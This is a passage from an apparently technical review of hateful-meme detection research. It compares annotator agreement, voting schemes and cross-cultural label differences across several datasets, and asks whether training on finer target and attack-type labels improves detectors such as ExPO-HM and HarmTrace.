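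In the WOAH 2021 data, the same moderators labeled both target and attack type for the same memes, so it offers the cleanest comparison of agreement on the two. Mathias and colleagues call both alpha values usable, citing a minimum of 0.66. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, set the minimum at 0.667 for tentative conclusions and 0.8 for firm ones, so the value for attack type is close to the minimum for tentative conclusions. The moderators did not reconsider whether the memes were hateful, so there is no matching figure for agreement on that question.

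Agreement in AHA-Memes is also lower for the attack types than for the yes-or-no label, and it is lower still, at 0.67, for the labels on harmless memes (humor, sarcasm and "other"). *AHA-Memes* calculates kappa separately for each label and each pair of annotators, then averages the results. Exclusion, the rarest attack type, therefore counts as much in the average as mocking, the most common.

A finer label need not lower agreement. HarMeme's annotators agreed more on the type of target than on whether a meme was very harmful, partially harmful or harmless. Pramanick and colleagues give the example of a meme that two annotators rated partially harmful and the third very harmful. Severity is a matter of degree, but it is usually obvious whether a target is a person or a company.

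In a trial on 200 memes, the HarMeme annotators' kappa was only 0.295 for harm and 0.373 for target. The trial helped them learn the definitions, and in the final round kappa rose to 0.695 for harm and 0.797 for target. Much of the early disagreement must therefore have come from uncertainty about the rules, although annotators who train together may also learn to make the same mistakes.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

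The agreement scores for attack types, 0.75 for AHA-Memes and 0.66 for WOAH 2021, are not directly comparable, so they don't establish that the Arabic annotators applied the labels more consistently. The first is an average of separate yes-or-no kappas, and the second is a single alpha for sets of labels. The groups were also prepared differently, as the Arabic annotators went through several rounds of training, during which the researchers revised the guidelines.

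Agreement also depends on which memes are included. WOAH 2021 measured it only on memes already labeled hateful. If a calculation also includes harmless memes, two annotators who both leave the attack type blank count as agreeing, and someone who sees no attack counts as disagreeing with everyone who sees one, so agreement on the type partly reflects agreement on whether a meme is hateful. For the Arabic dataset, the researchers selected 5,000 memes for annotation from 71,000, using provisional labels from the model Gemma-3-12B. This selection may have favored memes whose meaning is plain.

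Meme3W's agreement score of 0.908 for target category needs the most caution. Its annotators saw three models' proposed answers and could edit them. If the models all proposed "religion and caste" and neither annotator changed it, that counts as agreement, even if neither thought hard about it. The researchers also removed memes with unclear pictures before annotation, and people might have disagreed about some of them.

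Li and colleagues checked for this effect by having annotators label 200 memes without seeing the proposals. Agreement between these labels and the final ones was 0.827, averaged over category, entity, text mention and visual region. The same average for the original pairs of annotators was 0.841, so the proposals don't seem to have raised agreement much. The comparison is loose because the first figure measures agreement with the final labels and the second measures agreement between two people. An average can also hide a drop in one field. If the other three fields had stayed the same, category would have fallen from 0.908 to about 0.85, which is still high.

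### Why the form of attack is harder to label

Annotators can often identify the target largely from something in the picture or caption, such as a wheelchair, a headscarf or the word "Mexicans". To label the attack type, they have to decide what the meme's author meant and then choose between overlapping definitions.

In the WOAH 2021 scheme, the dehumanizing label overlaps with inferiority, because presenting a group as subhuman also implies that it is worth less than others. Two annotators who understand a picture of immigrants as rats in the same way may therefore label it differently. One may tick both labels, while the other ticks only dehumanizing because it is more specific.

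Mocking and contempt overlap for another reason. A cruel joke about disabled people is mocking, but it probably also shows the intense negative feeling that counts as contempt. Annotators have to judge that intensity themselves because the guidelines' short definitions set no threshold. Slurs usually express contempt too, so although they are particular words and should be easier to label, annotators must still decide whether to tick one label or both.

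Better guidelines could remove some of this disagreement, for example by saying that dehumanizing always implies inferiority, or that annotators should tick only the most specific label. Neither rule would help when people disagree about whether a joke is affectionate or cruel.

### What a majority vote erases

Most of these datasets settle disagreements by majority vote, which can fail when label definitions overlap. If three moderators agree that a meme is hateful but one labels it dehumanizing, one inferiority and one contempt, no label has a majority and the meme gets no attack type. This is probably why some hateful memes in the WOAH training set have no attack type.

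Voting can also discard the label of an annotator who was the only one to recognize an attack. *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) describes a meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne". Annotators in Germany labeled it hate speech, while those in the United States, Mexico, India and China did not. Cologne recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints after New Year's Eve 2015, nearly half of them for sexual offenses, and the events set off a dispute about refugees. Someone who doesn't know about these events would take the meme for a joke about a party.

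Suppose three people, from Ohio, Mexico City and Cologne, label this meme under the WOAH scheme. The first two call it harmless, while the third calls it hateful and ticks nationality and contempt. By majority vote, the dataset records the meme as harmless and leaves its category and attack type empty. It then has the same labels as a picture of fireworks, and a model that detects the attack is marked wrong.

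Majority voting would often miss an attack that depends on a reference few annotators know. Suppose one in five knows it, and researchers choose three annotators at random for each meme. At least one of the three will recognize the attack 49% of the time, but at least two will do so only 10% of the time. Using five annotators from the same pool lowers the chance that a majority recognizes it to 6%.

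### Agreement across five countries

The Cologne meme is one of 300 that Bui and colleagues translated from English into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. They collected captions from a meme-making website, had native speakers check the translations, and then recreated each meme in every language. At least five people from each country labeled each meme as hate speech or not, and a majority vote decided that country's label. The dataset has no finer labels, so it shows only how much nationality affects the yes-or-no decision.

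On average, two countries gave the same label to 74% of the memes. The United States and Germany agreed most often (78%), and the United States and India least often (67%). All five countries agreed on only 44% of the memes. The share of memes labeled hate speech ranged from 51% among American annotators to 63% among Chinese annotators.

Some of this disagreement has nothing to do with nationality, because any two small groups will disagree about some memes. Bui and colleagues estimated how much by drawing random groups of five from all the annotators. Two such groups agreed on 79% of the memes on average. Sorting people by country therefore lowers agreement by about five points overall and twelve points for the United States and India. These differences are statistically significant, but most of the disagreement between a typical pair of countries also appears between random groups. (The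 random groups mix nationalities, so some of their disagreement may be cultural too.)

Agreement also varied by subject, averaging 78% for memes about religion and 61% for memes about transgender people, the only LGBTQ+ topic in the dataset. Labels from the United States and China matched on 42% of the memes about transgender people, but this is one of fifteen topics, so the figure is based on a small number of memes.

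Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both the United States and India why American and Indian labels differed. About 85% of the reasons they gave were cultural, such as different social norms or a stereotype that exists in only one of the countries. Another 10% involved ambiguity in the annotation, and 5% involved language errors. The 85% figure could be too high, because people who know they are comparing two countries may be inclined to look for cultural reasons.

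A model's measured accuracy also depends on the annotators' country. Bui and colleagues tested five large vision-language models without training them on the memes. The best model's average score was 75.8% against the American annotators' labels and 63.1% against the Indian annotators' labels.

### The EXIST competitions

The organizers of EXIST, a series of competitions on detecting sexism in social media, kept the disagreement among annotators. They began with tweets in 2021 and added memes in 2024. *Overview of EXIST 2024* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2024) describes how they collected the memes from Google Images using 250 English and Spanish search terms. The dataset has about 4,000 training memes and 1,000 test memes.

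Six crowdworkers labeled each meme: a man and a woman from each of three age groups (18–22, 23–45 and 46 or older). The organizers released all six answers, along with each annotator's education, ethnicity and country of residence. There are three tasks:

- **Identification:** Is the meme sexist?
- **Intention:** Does the author express sexism (direct) or condemn it (judgemental)?
- **Category:** Which of five kinds of sexism does it involve? They are ideological and inequality (for example, discrediting feminism), stereotyping and dominance, objectification, sexual violence, and misogyny and non-sexual violence. A meme can have several.

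Annotators have low agreement even on whether a meme is sexist. Arcos, Rosso and Gomis-Vicent (2026), in *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes*, report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.282 for this label and about 0.19 for intention. Agreement is lowest for the category of misogyny and non-sexual violence, at 0.103. Of the 3,984 training memes they used, 614 (15%) had no majority on whether they were sexist.

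The definition of "sexist" may explain some of the disagreement. Memes that condemn sexism belong to the "judgemental" class, which is a subdivision of "sexist", so an annotator who uses the word in its ordinary sense and labels a feminist meme "not sexist" is wrong under the dataset's definition. A competing team also seems to have misunderstood the class. *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (2026) defines judgemental memes as ones with "implicit or ironic sexist intent", almost the opposite of what the organizers meant.

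A competing system can submit soft or hard predictions. For the soft evaluation, it predicts the share of annotators who chose each label. If four of the six annotators called a meme sexist, the ideal prediction is 0.67. For the hard evaluation, it predicts definite labels, which the organizers compare with labels derived from the votes. According to *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025), a meme counts as sexist if at least four annotators say so, but a category needs only two votes. The category rule keeps minority readings that an ordinary majority vote would discard. The hard evaluation excludes memes without a clear winner, which include many of the most contested ones.

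The official measure, ICM, gives more credit for rare labels and takes account of how labels are related. It uses information content, IC, which is 1 bit for a label that applies to half of the memes and 3 bits for one that applies to an eighth:

$$\text{ICM} = 2\,\text{IC}(\text{system}) + 2\,\text{IC}(\text{correct}) - 3\,\text{IC}(\text{both combined})$$

Suppose half of all memes are sexist, an eighth involve objectification and another eighth involve stereotyping. These are the scores for a meme whose correct label is objectification:

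| System's answer | Calculation | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Objectification | 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 − 3 × 3 | 3 |
| Sexist, no category | 2 × 1 + 2 × 3 − 3 × 3 | −1 |
| Stereotyping | 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 − 3 × 5 | −3 |
| Not sexist | 2 × 1 + 2 × 3 − 3 × 4 | −4 |

Choosing the wrong kind of sexism lowers the score less than missing the sexism altogether, whereas F1 penalizes both errors equally. In the stereotyping row, the two labels together have 5 bits rather than 6 because both include "sexist", which counts once. The organizers then rescale the results so that perfect answers score 1 and giving no answers scores 0. The soft version, ICM-Soft, applies the same idea to the shares of votes.

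In 2024, 41 teams entered the meme identification task, 18 the intention task and 22 the category task. In 2025 the numbers fell to 15, 13 and 12, although the competition as a whole grew. Most teams still preferred definite answers in 2025, when the meme identification task received 18 hard submissions and 8 soft ones.

The 2026 edition covers only memes and TikTok videos. The *BioSentinel* team trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual text model, to predict the annotators' vote shares for intention. Its rescaled soft score on memes was 0.323, compared with 0.284 for a baseline that gives every meme the same overall distribution of labels. It ranked 40th in the soft evaluation. Its hard score was 0.378, compared with 0.238 for always choosing the most common label. In 2025, the best systems on the tweet version of the intention task scored 0.465 (soft) and 0.662 (hard), but that version has an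 additional class for people reporting sexism they have experienced.

The organizers have also begun to record people's physiological and behavioral responses as they look at the memes and videos, according to UNED's *Why EXIST?*, the page for the 2026 edition. Arcos and colleagues made similar recordings of eye movements, heart rate and brain activity with 16 people. Adding these to a model that already used the caption and a description of the meme raised its AUROC for identification by 3.4%, to 0.794. They argue that such signals are more objective than labels, but they trained and tested the model on majority labels. The result therefore shows that the recordings help predict how most annotators voted. It can't show that the majority was right, or help with a meme that only one annotator understood.

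### One gold label or every vote

A platform needs a single answer because it must either leave a meme up or take it down. Researchers comparing two detectors also need a fixed set of correct answers, usually called gold labels. Annotators who apply a written policy aren't being asked for their personal reaction. If the policy bans comparing people to animals, an annotator who lets such a comparison pass has made a mistake, and keeping that vote as a "perspective" would teach a model the same mistake. The HarMeme trial supports this view, since training the annotators removed much of the disagreement.

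Vote shares from a small panel are also imprecise. Suppose two thirds of all possible annotators would call a certain meme sexist. A panel of six would produce a majority for "sexist" 68% of the time, a tie 22% and a majority for "not sexist" 10%. A model that learns to predict the exact share is partly learning which six people happened to answer. A single majority-vote gold label is also unreliable, as it would be wrong or missing for this meme about a third of the time.

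Plaza and colleagues argue for keeping every vote because people of different backgrounds perceive sexism differently, and a single label hides this. They also claim that learning from disagreement makes systems more accurate, but the 2024 and 2025 results don't establish that, because they don't compare the same systems trained on individual votes and on majority labels. A stronger, practical reason to keep the votes is that anyone who has them can calculate a majority label or apply a different threshold, while nobody can recover them from a majority label. A platform could also use split votes to choose which memes a specialist should review.

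Datasets should release the individual votes even if they also publish gold labels, since this takes almost no extra work once the votes are cast. For memes that depend on special knowledge, though, the votes are not enough. One vote out of six could come from the only person who understood the reference or from someone who clicked the wrong button, and the annotators' age and education, which EXIST publishes, won't show which. A short written reason from each annotator who sees an attack would help distinguish the two cases, and a specialist could then check the reason and overrule the other five annotators.

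## Whether training on finer labels improves hate detection

The most direct way to test whether finer labels improve hate detection is to train the same detector with and without them, but few experiments do this. The most informative ones come from ExPO-HM, a detector that Mei and colleagues presented in October 2025. After ordinary training on Hateful Memes, the version with finer labels was slightly worse than the version with yes-or-no labels. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, it was more than five points better. Even so, the finished detector was only about one point better than a strong rival that gives just a yes-or-no verdict.

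### Ways to train on finer labels

The simplest approach is to give one model several outputs: one for whether a meme is hateful, one for its target and one for its attack type. Each output has a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a weighted sum of the losses:

$$L = L_{\text{hate}} + \lambda_{\text{target}} L_{\text{target}} + \lambda_{\text{attack}} L_{\text{attack}}$$

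The researcher chooses the two values of λ, which set how much the finer labels count. If both are zero, the result is an ordinary binary detector. Suppose both are 0.5, the binary loss is 0.5, and the two finer-label losses are 0.8 and 1.2. The total is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.5, so two thirds of it comes from the finer labels, and training may make the model better at classifying attacks but worse at detecting hate.

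Finer labels might help because hateful memes vary so much. A joke about a man in a wheelchair and a demand to expel worshippers share almost nothing except the label "hateful". A model trained only on this label has to learn without guidance that it covers several kinds of attack. Finer labels also make some shortcuts less useful. A model that flags every meme containing the word "kitchen" gets many of MAMI's binary labels right, but the word alone doesn't indicate whether the meme also threatens violence.

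There are also good reasons to expect finer labels to make detection worse. Annotators often disagree about the form of an attack, so these labels are noisy, and some are very rare. In most schemes, every harmless meme has the same empty label, so the finer labels add detail about hateful memes but not about harmless memes that look hateful. Those harmless memes caused most of the common errors in MAMI's binary task.

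A hierarchy makes the decision in two steps. It estimates the probability that a meme is hateful, then the probability of each attack type if it is, and multiplies them:

$$P(\text{mocking}) = P(\text{hateful}) \times P(\text{mocking} \mid \text{hateful})$$

A hierarchical classifier first estimates the probability that a meme is hateful, then the probability of each attack type if it is. If a meme has a 0.6 probability of being hateful and a 0.5 probability of mocking if hateful, the probability of hateful mocking is 0.3. A hierarchy avoids contradictions, such as labeling a meme harmless but assigning it an attack type. But if researchers train the two steps separately, the finer labels can't affect whether a meme is classified as hateful. They can affect that decision only if the steps share weights, or if a later rule lets the attack types overturn it.

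Researchers can also train a separate module, usually a small set of added weights, for each task and then combine the modules. This reduces the effect of attack-label errors on the weights that determine the verdict, but the verdict may also benefit less from accurate labels. Mei and colleagues mention two systems that used finer annotations in training: Mod-Hate (2024), a modular network that learns from few examples, and IntMeme (2025), which explains its decisions. Neither paper reported how well its system predicted the finer labels. To determine what the annotations contributed to such a system's binary score, researchers would need to compare it with a version trained on binary labels alone.

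Another approach is to have a vision-language model write down the target and attack type before the verdict. Each word the model produces depends on the words before it, so a model that has just written "this dehumanizes disabled people" will probably go on to answer "hateful". Mistakes carry over to the verdict too, so a model that first describes a cruel pun as harmless wordplay will probably answer "not hateful".

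### Early results from WOAH and MAMI

The WOAH 2021 teams trained a separate model for each task, so the closest evidence from that competition is a comparison by Kougia and Pavlopoulos. In it, finer labels made a text model worse at detecting hate.

The organizers of the MAMI competition on misogynous memes built five simple baseline systems, two of which learned the binary label and the types of misogyny together. These are the binary scores that Fersini and colleagues report:

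| Baseline | Input | Trained on types | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Caption | No | 0.639 |
| Hierarchical | Caption | Yes | 0.650 |
| Image | Picture | No | 0.640 |
| Image and text | Both | No | 0.543 |
| Flat multi-label | Both | Yes | 0.437 |

The hierarchical baseline had the highest score of the five, but it beat the plain text baseline by only 0.011, or roughly 11 of the 1,000 test memes, which could easily be chance. The flat multi-label baseline scored 0.106 below the plain image-and-text baseline. These comparisons are fairer than comparing the hierarchical and flat baselines with each other, because the baselines in each pair had the same input. The hierarchical baseline used only captions, while the flat one also used pictures, so a difference between them could come from the hierarchy or from the pictures.

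Fersini and colleagues describe the systems only briefly, so even these pairs may differ in other ways. The image-and-text baseline also did worse than either text or images alone, so its design probably had a problem unrelated to labels.

Several teams in the competition trained on both tasks at once. *MMVAE at semeval-2022 task 5* (Gu, Castro and Tyson, 2022) describes a system that compresses the picture and caption into a shared representation, then predicts both the binary label and the type. It scored 0.723 on the binary task, 16th of 65 teams, and 0.634 on types. *taochen at SemEval-2022 Task 5* (Tao and Kim, 2022) uses multi-task learning to transfer knowledge between the tasks and combines the result with models trained on each task alone. The combined system scored 0.716 on the binary task and 0.706 on types. The PAIC team, whose paper's title also mentions multi-task learning,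 scored 0.755 and 0.731.

All three did better than the median team on the binary task, but they also used different models, features and ensembles, so their ranks can't show whether the type labels helped.

SRCB, which won the binary task, trained a separate classifier for each label. It then applied rules that let the type classifiers' outputs override uncertain binary predictions, which raised the binary score by 0.015. The finer labels did improve detection here, although the same rules might help less on new memes.

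### How ExPO-HM works

Mei and colleagues modeled ExPO-HM's training of a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, on the training of human moderators.

They first fine-tune the model on what they call a policy manual. For each dataset, a human expert condensed the annotation guidelines into a list of labels with one-line definitions. The model is given a meme with the list and trained to answer with the correct finer labels, or "Benign" if the meme is harmless. For the meme about the worshippers, the correct answers would be "religion" and "exclusion". The model isn't trained to write explanations at this stage.

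Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an explanation followed by an answer and receives a numerical reward. The method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same meme, and training compares each one's reward, $r_g$, with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_g = \frac{r_g - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

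Training makes responses with a positive $A_g$ more likely and those with a negative $A_g$ less likely. A response earns 1 point for the right format and up to 1 more for a correct answer. On questions about finer labels, a partly correct answer earns partial credit, and an answer that lists too many labels loses some credit.

During the first half of this stage, the model answers only questions about targets and attack types. The second half mixes these equally with questions about whether the meme is hateful. Mei and colleagues tried other schedules and found similar results as long as the target and attack-type questions came first.

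The order might matter because a yes-or-no reward gives the model little information. Suppose two responses both call the wheelchair meme hateful, one because it mocks disabled people and the other because of an insult to the man's religion that isn't there. Both get the full reward on the yes-or-no question, but only the first gets it on the question about targets.

A yes-or-no reward also often gives every response the same score. If a model writes eight responses and each has a 90% chance of the right verdict, all eight are right for 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of memes. When that happens, every $A_g$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that meme. If each response instead has a 50% chance of naming the right target, all eight get the same score less than 1% of the time.

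ExPO-HM also has a reward for confidence. After the model writes its explanation, Mei and colleagues measure how evenly it spreads its probability over the possible answers, a quantity they call conditional decision entropy. An entropy near zero means that the model is almost certain. The reward depends on both this certainty and whether the answer is right (the percentages are their conversions for a yes-or-no question):

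| Answer | Probability the model gives its answer | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 98.7% or more | 0.20 |
| Right | 89% or less | 0 |
| Wrong | 98.7% or more | −0.05 |
| Wrong | 89% or less | 0.20 |

Between the two thresholds, the reward changes gradually. A hesitant wrong answer gets the same bonus as a confident right one, but the right one still earns more because it also gets the point for accuracy.

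The reward is meant to make the model confident when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong, but the trained model is usually very confident in both cases. On the validation memes, its average entropy was 0.019 for right answers and 0.048 for wrong ones, both well below the threshold for full confidence. The GRPO baseline, trained without this reward, was less confident in both cases, and on average slightly less confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

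### What ExPO-HM's experiments show about labels

Mei and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on Hateful Memes with five kinds of initial training, which they call a warm-up. They scored each version twice, once after the warm-up and once after the same reinforcement learning. The scores are binary macro-F1, multiplied by 100, and the model always explained its answer first:

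| Warm-up | After the warm-up | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 73.3 |
| Yes-or-no labels | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| Finer labels | 72.5 | 78.9 |
| Finer labels with the policy manual | 74.3 | 81.1 |
| Explanations written by people | 72.2 | 79.2 |

The middle column compares fine-tuning on different labels without the later stages. Finer labels scored 1.6 points lower than yes-or-no labels, and adding the manual brought the score back to about the yes-or-no level. On their own, these results suggest that finer labels don't improve detection.

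Reinforcement learning raised the score of the model that had started with finer labels by 6.4 points, but did not improve the score of the model that had started with yes-or-no labels. Mei and colleagues suggest that a binary warm-up doesn't teach the concepts a model needs to reason about a meme. It may also train the model to settle on "yes" or "no" straight away, so that its explanation hardly affects the answer.

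Mei and colleagues write that the binary warm-up led to worse results than no warm-up. With the warm-up, the scores for target, attack type and explanation quality were worse, but the binary score was 0.2 points higher.

Every row of the table uses finer labels in reinforcement learning, so the table doesn't compare training with and without them. The model with the yes-or-no warm-up spent half of its reinforcement learning answering only questions about targets and attack types, and still finished at 73.5. Including finer labels somewhere in training is therefore not enough to improve detection. This model might also have done better with only yes-or-no questions in reinforcement learning, in which case the 5.4-point gap between the two warm-ups would exaggerate the value of finer labels.

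The last row suggests that finer labels have no special advantage over other detailed information. A warm-up on human-written explanations, without finer labels at that stage, led to a final score of 79.2, slightly above the 78.9 for finer labels without the manual. Labels may still be the better choice in practice, because an annotator can tick "disability" and "mocking" much faster than they can write a sentence about the joke.

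Another set of experiments added ExPO-HM's components one at a time. Each row includes the components above it:

| Training | Binary macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Finer-label warm-up, then GRPO on finer and binary questions in random order | 74.5 |
| Policy manual in the warm-up | 75.8 |
| Finer questions before binary ones | 78.4 |
| Confidence reward | 81.1 |

All four versions had finer labels in both stages, so the 6.6-point gap between the top and bottom rows comes from how Mei and colleagues used the labels. The manual added 1.3 points, asking the finer questions first added 2.6, and the confidence reward added 2.7. Asking finer questions first requires finer labels, but someone could add the confidence reward to a model that trains only on yes-or-no labels.

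Putting the finer questions first also changed the model's responses. Their average length on binary questions grew from 28 tokens (words or parts of words) to 52. One hateful meme joked that the wheelchair is the hardest part of a vegetable to eat. The model trained with plain GRPO described this as a play on words that targeted nobody. The full ExPO-HM model identified "vegetable" as a dehumanizing term for the person in the wheelchair.

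A model can classify a meme correctly and still explain it badly. ExPO-HM correctly classified a meme showing dogs with the caption "a group of men" as hateful, but its explanation also described the meme as prejudiced against animals. When people rated the explanations for helpfulness from 0 to 4, the average was 2.2 for ExPO-HM and 1.6 for plain GRPO. A 2 means that a moderator could use the explanation only after major edits.

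### Against a strong binary detector

RA-HMD, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, is a stronger baseline. It fine-tunes the vision-language model in two stages, then classifies a meme with the help of similar memes that it retrieves. Mei and colleagues call it the best direct detector, meaning one that gives a verdict without an explanation. They don't list the labels it trains on, but it seems to learn only from yes-or-no labels, because they discuss it with other binary systems and report no finer-label scores for it.

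These are binary macro-F1 scores on three datasets, all with the same 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Explains first | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 75.0 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Yes | 74.5 | 72.8 | 68.3 |
| Plain GRPO | Yes | 74.5 | 76.8 | 73.2 |
| RA-HMD | No | 80.2 | 81.0 | 77.8 |
| ExPO-HM | Yes | 81.1 | 82.3 | 78.7 |

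ExPO-HM beats RA-HMD by 0.9 points of macro-F1 on Hateful Memes, 1.3 on MAMI and 0.9 on PrideMM. Because the test sets are nearly balanced, a point of macro-F1 is roughly a point of accuracy, so the gaps amount to about 9 of 1,000 memes, 13 of 1,000 and 5 of 507, respectively.

Gaps of this size could be due to chance. If two detectors disagree on 15% of 1,000 memes, sampling alone makes the difference between their scores vary by about 1.2 points in either direction. All three gaps favor ExPO-HM, which is some evidence that it is better, but not strong evidence, because the gaps are small.

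ExPO-HM's lead over ordinary direct fine-tuning is larger, between 3.1 and 6.1 points. With the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, the lead is between 1.3 and 2.8 points. But RA-HMD gets most of that improvement without explanations and apparently without finer labels, so the gap is weak evidence of the labels' value.

ExPO-HM also explains its decisions, which RA-HMD was not primarily built to do. Mei and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score each model's explanations from 0 to 10 by comparing them with ones written by people, and ExPO-HM scored 6.2 to RA-HMD's 5.5. A platform that needs explanations would have reason to prefer ExPO-HM even if the two detected hate equally well.

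### HarmTrace and the separation of verdict from target

Li and colleagues introduced HarmTrace in August 2026 to improve full target descriptions in Meme3W. Meme3W's main measure, Joint Record Accuracy (JRA), requires both the verdict (harmful or harmless) and the target fields to be correct. Li and colleagues also report accuracy on the verdict alone, so their experiments show how focusing on target descriptions affects that accuracy.

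Li and colleagues first fine-tuned a smaller model on answers from Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote an analysis and a full set of labels for each of the 9,066 training memes. They used only the 6,005 answers whose labels all matched the human-verified ones. The target's name is only a word or two in a long response, so ordinary fine-tuning hardly penalizes a wrong name. HarmTrace therefore gives each token of the name ten times the weight of any other token.

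The reinforcement learning is a version of GRPO with separate rewards for the verdict and the target. Suppose that a model writes four responses to a harmful meme. Two give the correct verdict, with target rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other two call the meme harmless:

| Response | Verdict reward | Target reward | $A$ with one combined reward | $A$ with separate rewards | $A$ with separate rewards and an anchor |
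|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, better target | 1 | 0.6 | 1.13 | 2.00 | 0.73 |
| Harmful, worse target | 1 | 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Harmless | 0 | – | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Harmless | 0 | – | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

If the verdict and target rewards are simply added together, the two responses with the correct verdict get almost the same $A$, and the model learns little about which target was better. HarmTrace instead calculates $A$ for the verdict over all four responses and for the target over only the two with the correct verdict, then adds the results. This widens the difference in $A$ between the better target and the worse one.

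It also encourages a response too strongly when its target reward is only 0.6. HarmTrace therefore includes an imaginary perfect response, with a reward of 1, when it calculates the average and standard deviation of the target rewards. Li and colleagues call this a virtual positive anchor. In the example, it reduces the better response's value from 2.00 to 0.73. The anchor also lets the model learn when all the target rewards are equal but imperfect, since every response's target value would otherwise be zero.

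The example also shows how this could hurt detection. With the anchor, the response with the worse target description gets a slightly negative value despite its correct verdict, so training makes it a little less likely. A model could learn to avoid correct verdicts on memes whose targets it describes poorly.

That didn't happen overall. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, with each row adding to the one before:

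| Stage | Verdict accuracy | JRA |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.75% | 17.58% |
| Fine-tuning on worked answers | 77.80% | 43.15% |
| Extra weight on the target's name | 78.65% | 45.89% |
| GRPO with a combined reward | 78.74% | 49.09% |
| Separate rewards | 79.12% | 50.91% |
| Anchor | 80.15% | 52.51% |

Accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points in total, a net gain of 68 correct answers on the 1,063 test memes. With another model, InternVL3-8B, it rose from 71.97% to 80.06%. A model can evidently learn to describe targets in detail without getting worse at judging whether a meme is hateful.

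It is harder to say that training on finer labels makes a model better, because none of the reported versions learned from the verdict labels alone. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from the targets. Fine-tuning on worked answers provided 4.1 of the 6.4 points, but those answers also taught the model how Meme3W separates harmful from harmless memes and how a larger model analyzes them. Fine-tuning on verdicts alone might have produced much of that gain.

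The later changes had small and uneven effects on accuracy. Weighting the target's name by 10 raised accuracy by 0.85 points over equal weighting, but weights of 5 and 15 lowered it by 0.47 and 0.66 points. Separating the rewards raised accuracy by 0.38 points in the main experiment, but lowered it by 0.10 and 0.57 points when reinforcement learning started from two other versions of the model. JRA rose in all these comparisons, showing that descriptions of the target improved even when accuracy fell.

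Li and colleagues also adapted ExPO-HM's reinforcement learning to Meme3W, where it reached 78.93% accuracy, compared with 80.15% for HarmTrace. However, it started from a model without the extra weight on the target's name. HarmTrace's reinforcement learning reached 78.65% from that same model, so the two methods are about equally good at verdicts. HarmTrace was slightly better at the full record (49.54% against 48.86%).

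With about 1,000 test memes, differences of less than a point mean little. Li and colleagues give confidence intervals for JRA but not for accuracy.

### How much of the gain comes from labels

Explaining before answering does not reliably improve detection. In ordinary fine-tuning, it lowered the binary score by 0.5 points on Hateful Memes, 5.3 on MAMI and 7.3 on PrideMM. Without any training, it raised the score by 6.1 points on Hateful Memes and 0.5 on MAMI, but lowered it by 5.8 on PrideMM.

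Extra training also doesn't fully explain ExPO-HM's lead. Mei and colleagues gave plain GRPO the same computing budget as ExPO-HM, and it scored 5.5 to 6.6 points lower on the three datasets. Extra training could explain part of ExPO-HM's lead over ordinary fine-tuning, which used one GPU while ExPO-HM used eight for about four hours.

The policy manual seems to help. It added 2.2 points when Mei and colleagues used it with the rest of ExPO-HM, and 1.3 with plain GRPO. They didn't test it with yes-or-no labels, so its definitions might help just as much when the model only has to answer "hateful" or "not hateful".

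Their results for U-CoT+, a system that relies on human guidance in its prompts, give a hint of this. It scored 79.9 on MAMI, compared with 78.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison is loose because U-CoT+ uses a 14-billion-parameter model for its answers. It also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the other two datasets.

Finer labels probably contribute something beyond the definitions. A warm-up on finer labels prepared the model for reinforcement learning much better than one on yes-or-no labels, even without the manual. But this single result comes from one model on one dataset, and both versions used finer labels in the later stage. The improvement over the best binary detector is at most about a point and may be due to chance.

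On this evidence, a team that wants only more accurate verdicts has little reason to pay for finer labels on thousands of training memes. A team that wants a detector to explain its verdicts has more reason to. On MAMI and PrideMM, detectors trained with ordinary fine-tuning or plain GRPO gave less accurate verdicts when they also had to explain them. ExPO-HM, which uses finer labels throughout its training, avoided that loss of accuracy.

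Two more runs of ExPO-HM would answer much of the remaining question. One would use yes-or-no labels in both stages, with the same policy manual and confidence reward. The other would keep the finer labels but shuffle them among the hateful memes, so that the wheelchair joke might carry the labels "religion" and "exclusion". If the model trained on shuffled labels detected hate as well as the original, the benefit would come from practicing on more varied questions, not from the annotators' choice of categories. Each run takes 32 GPU-hours, so both together would cost far less than labeling the memes did.

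## What finer labels make it possible to measure

Researchers can run an ordinary yes-or-no detector on a test set and use finer labels to count its misses separately for each target and attack type, without training the detector on those labels. Only the hateful test memes need labels. WOAH 2021's test set has 480 hateful memes, which would cost less than $400 to label at the 80 cents a meme paid for the Arabic dataset.

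Few published studies report these counts, and the rarest labels apply to too few memes to give a reliable error rate. Moderators might also use the labels directly, but in the one experiment with professional moderators, a general description of the violation did not make them faster.

### Error rates by target

Suppose two detectors run on the same 400 hateful memes, each of which attacks one kind of group:

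| Target | Hateful memes | Found by detector A | Found by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 160 | 120 (75%) | 130 (81%) |
| Race | 160 | 120 (75%) | 126 (79%) |
| Sex | 60 | 45 (75%) | 40 (67%) |
| Disability | 20 | 15 (75%) | 4 (20%) |
| All | 400 | 300 (75%) | 300 (75%) |

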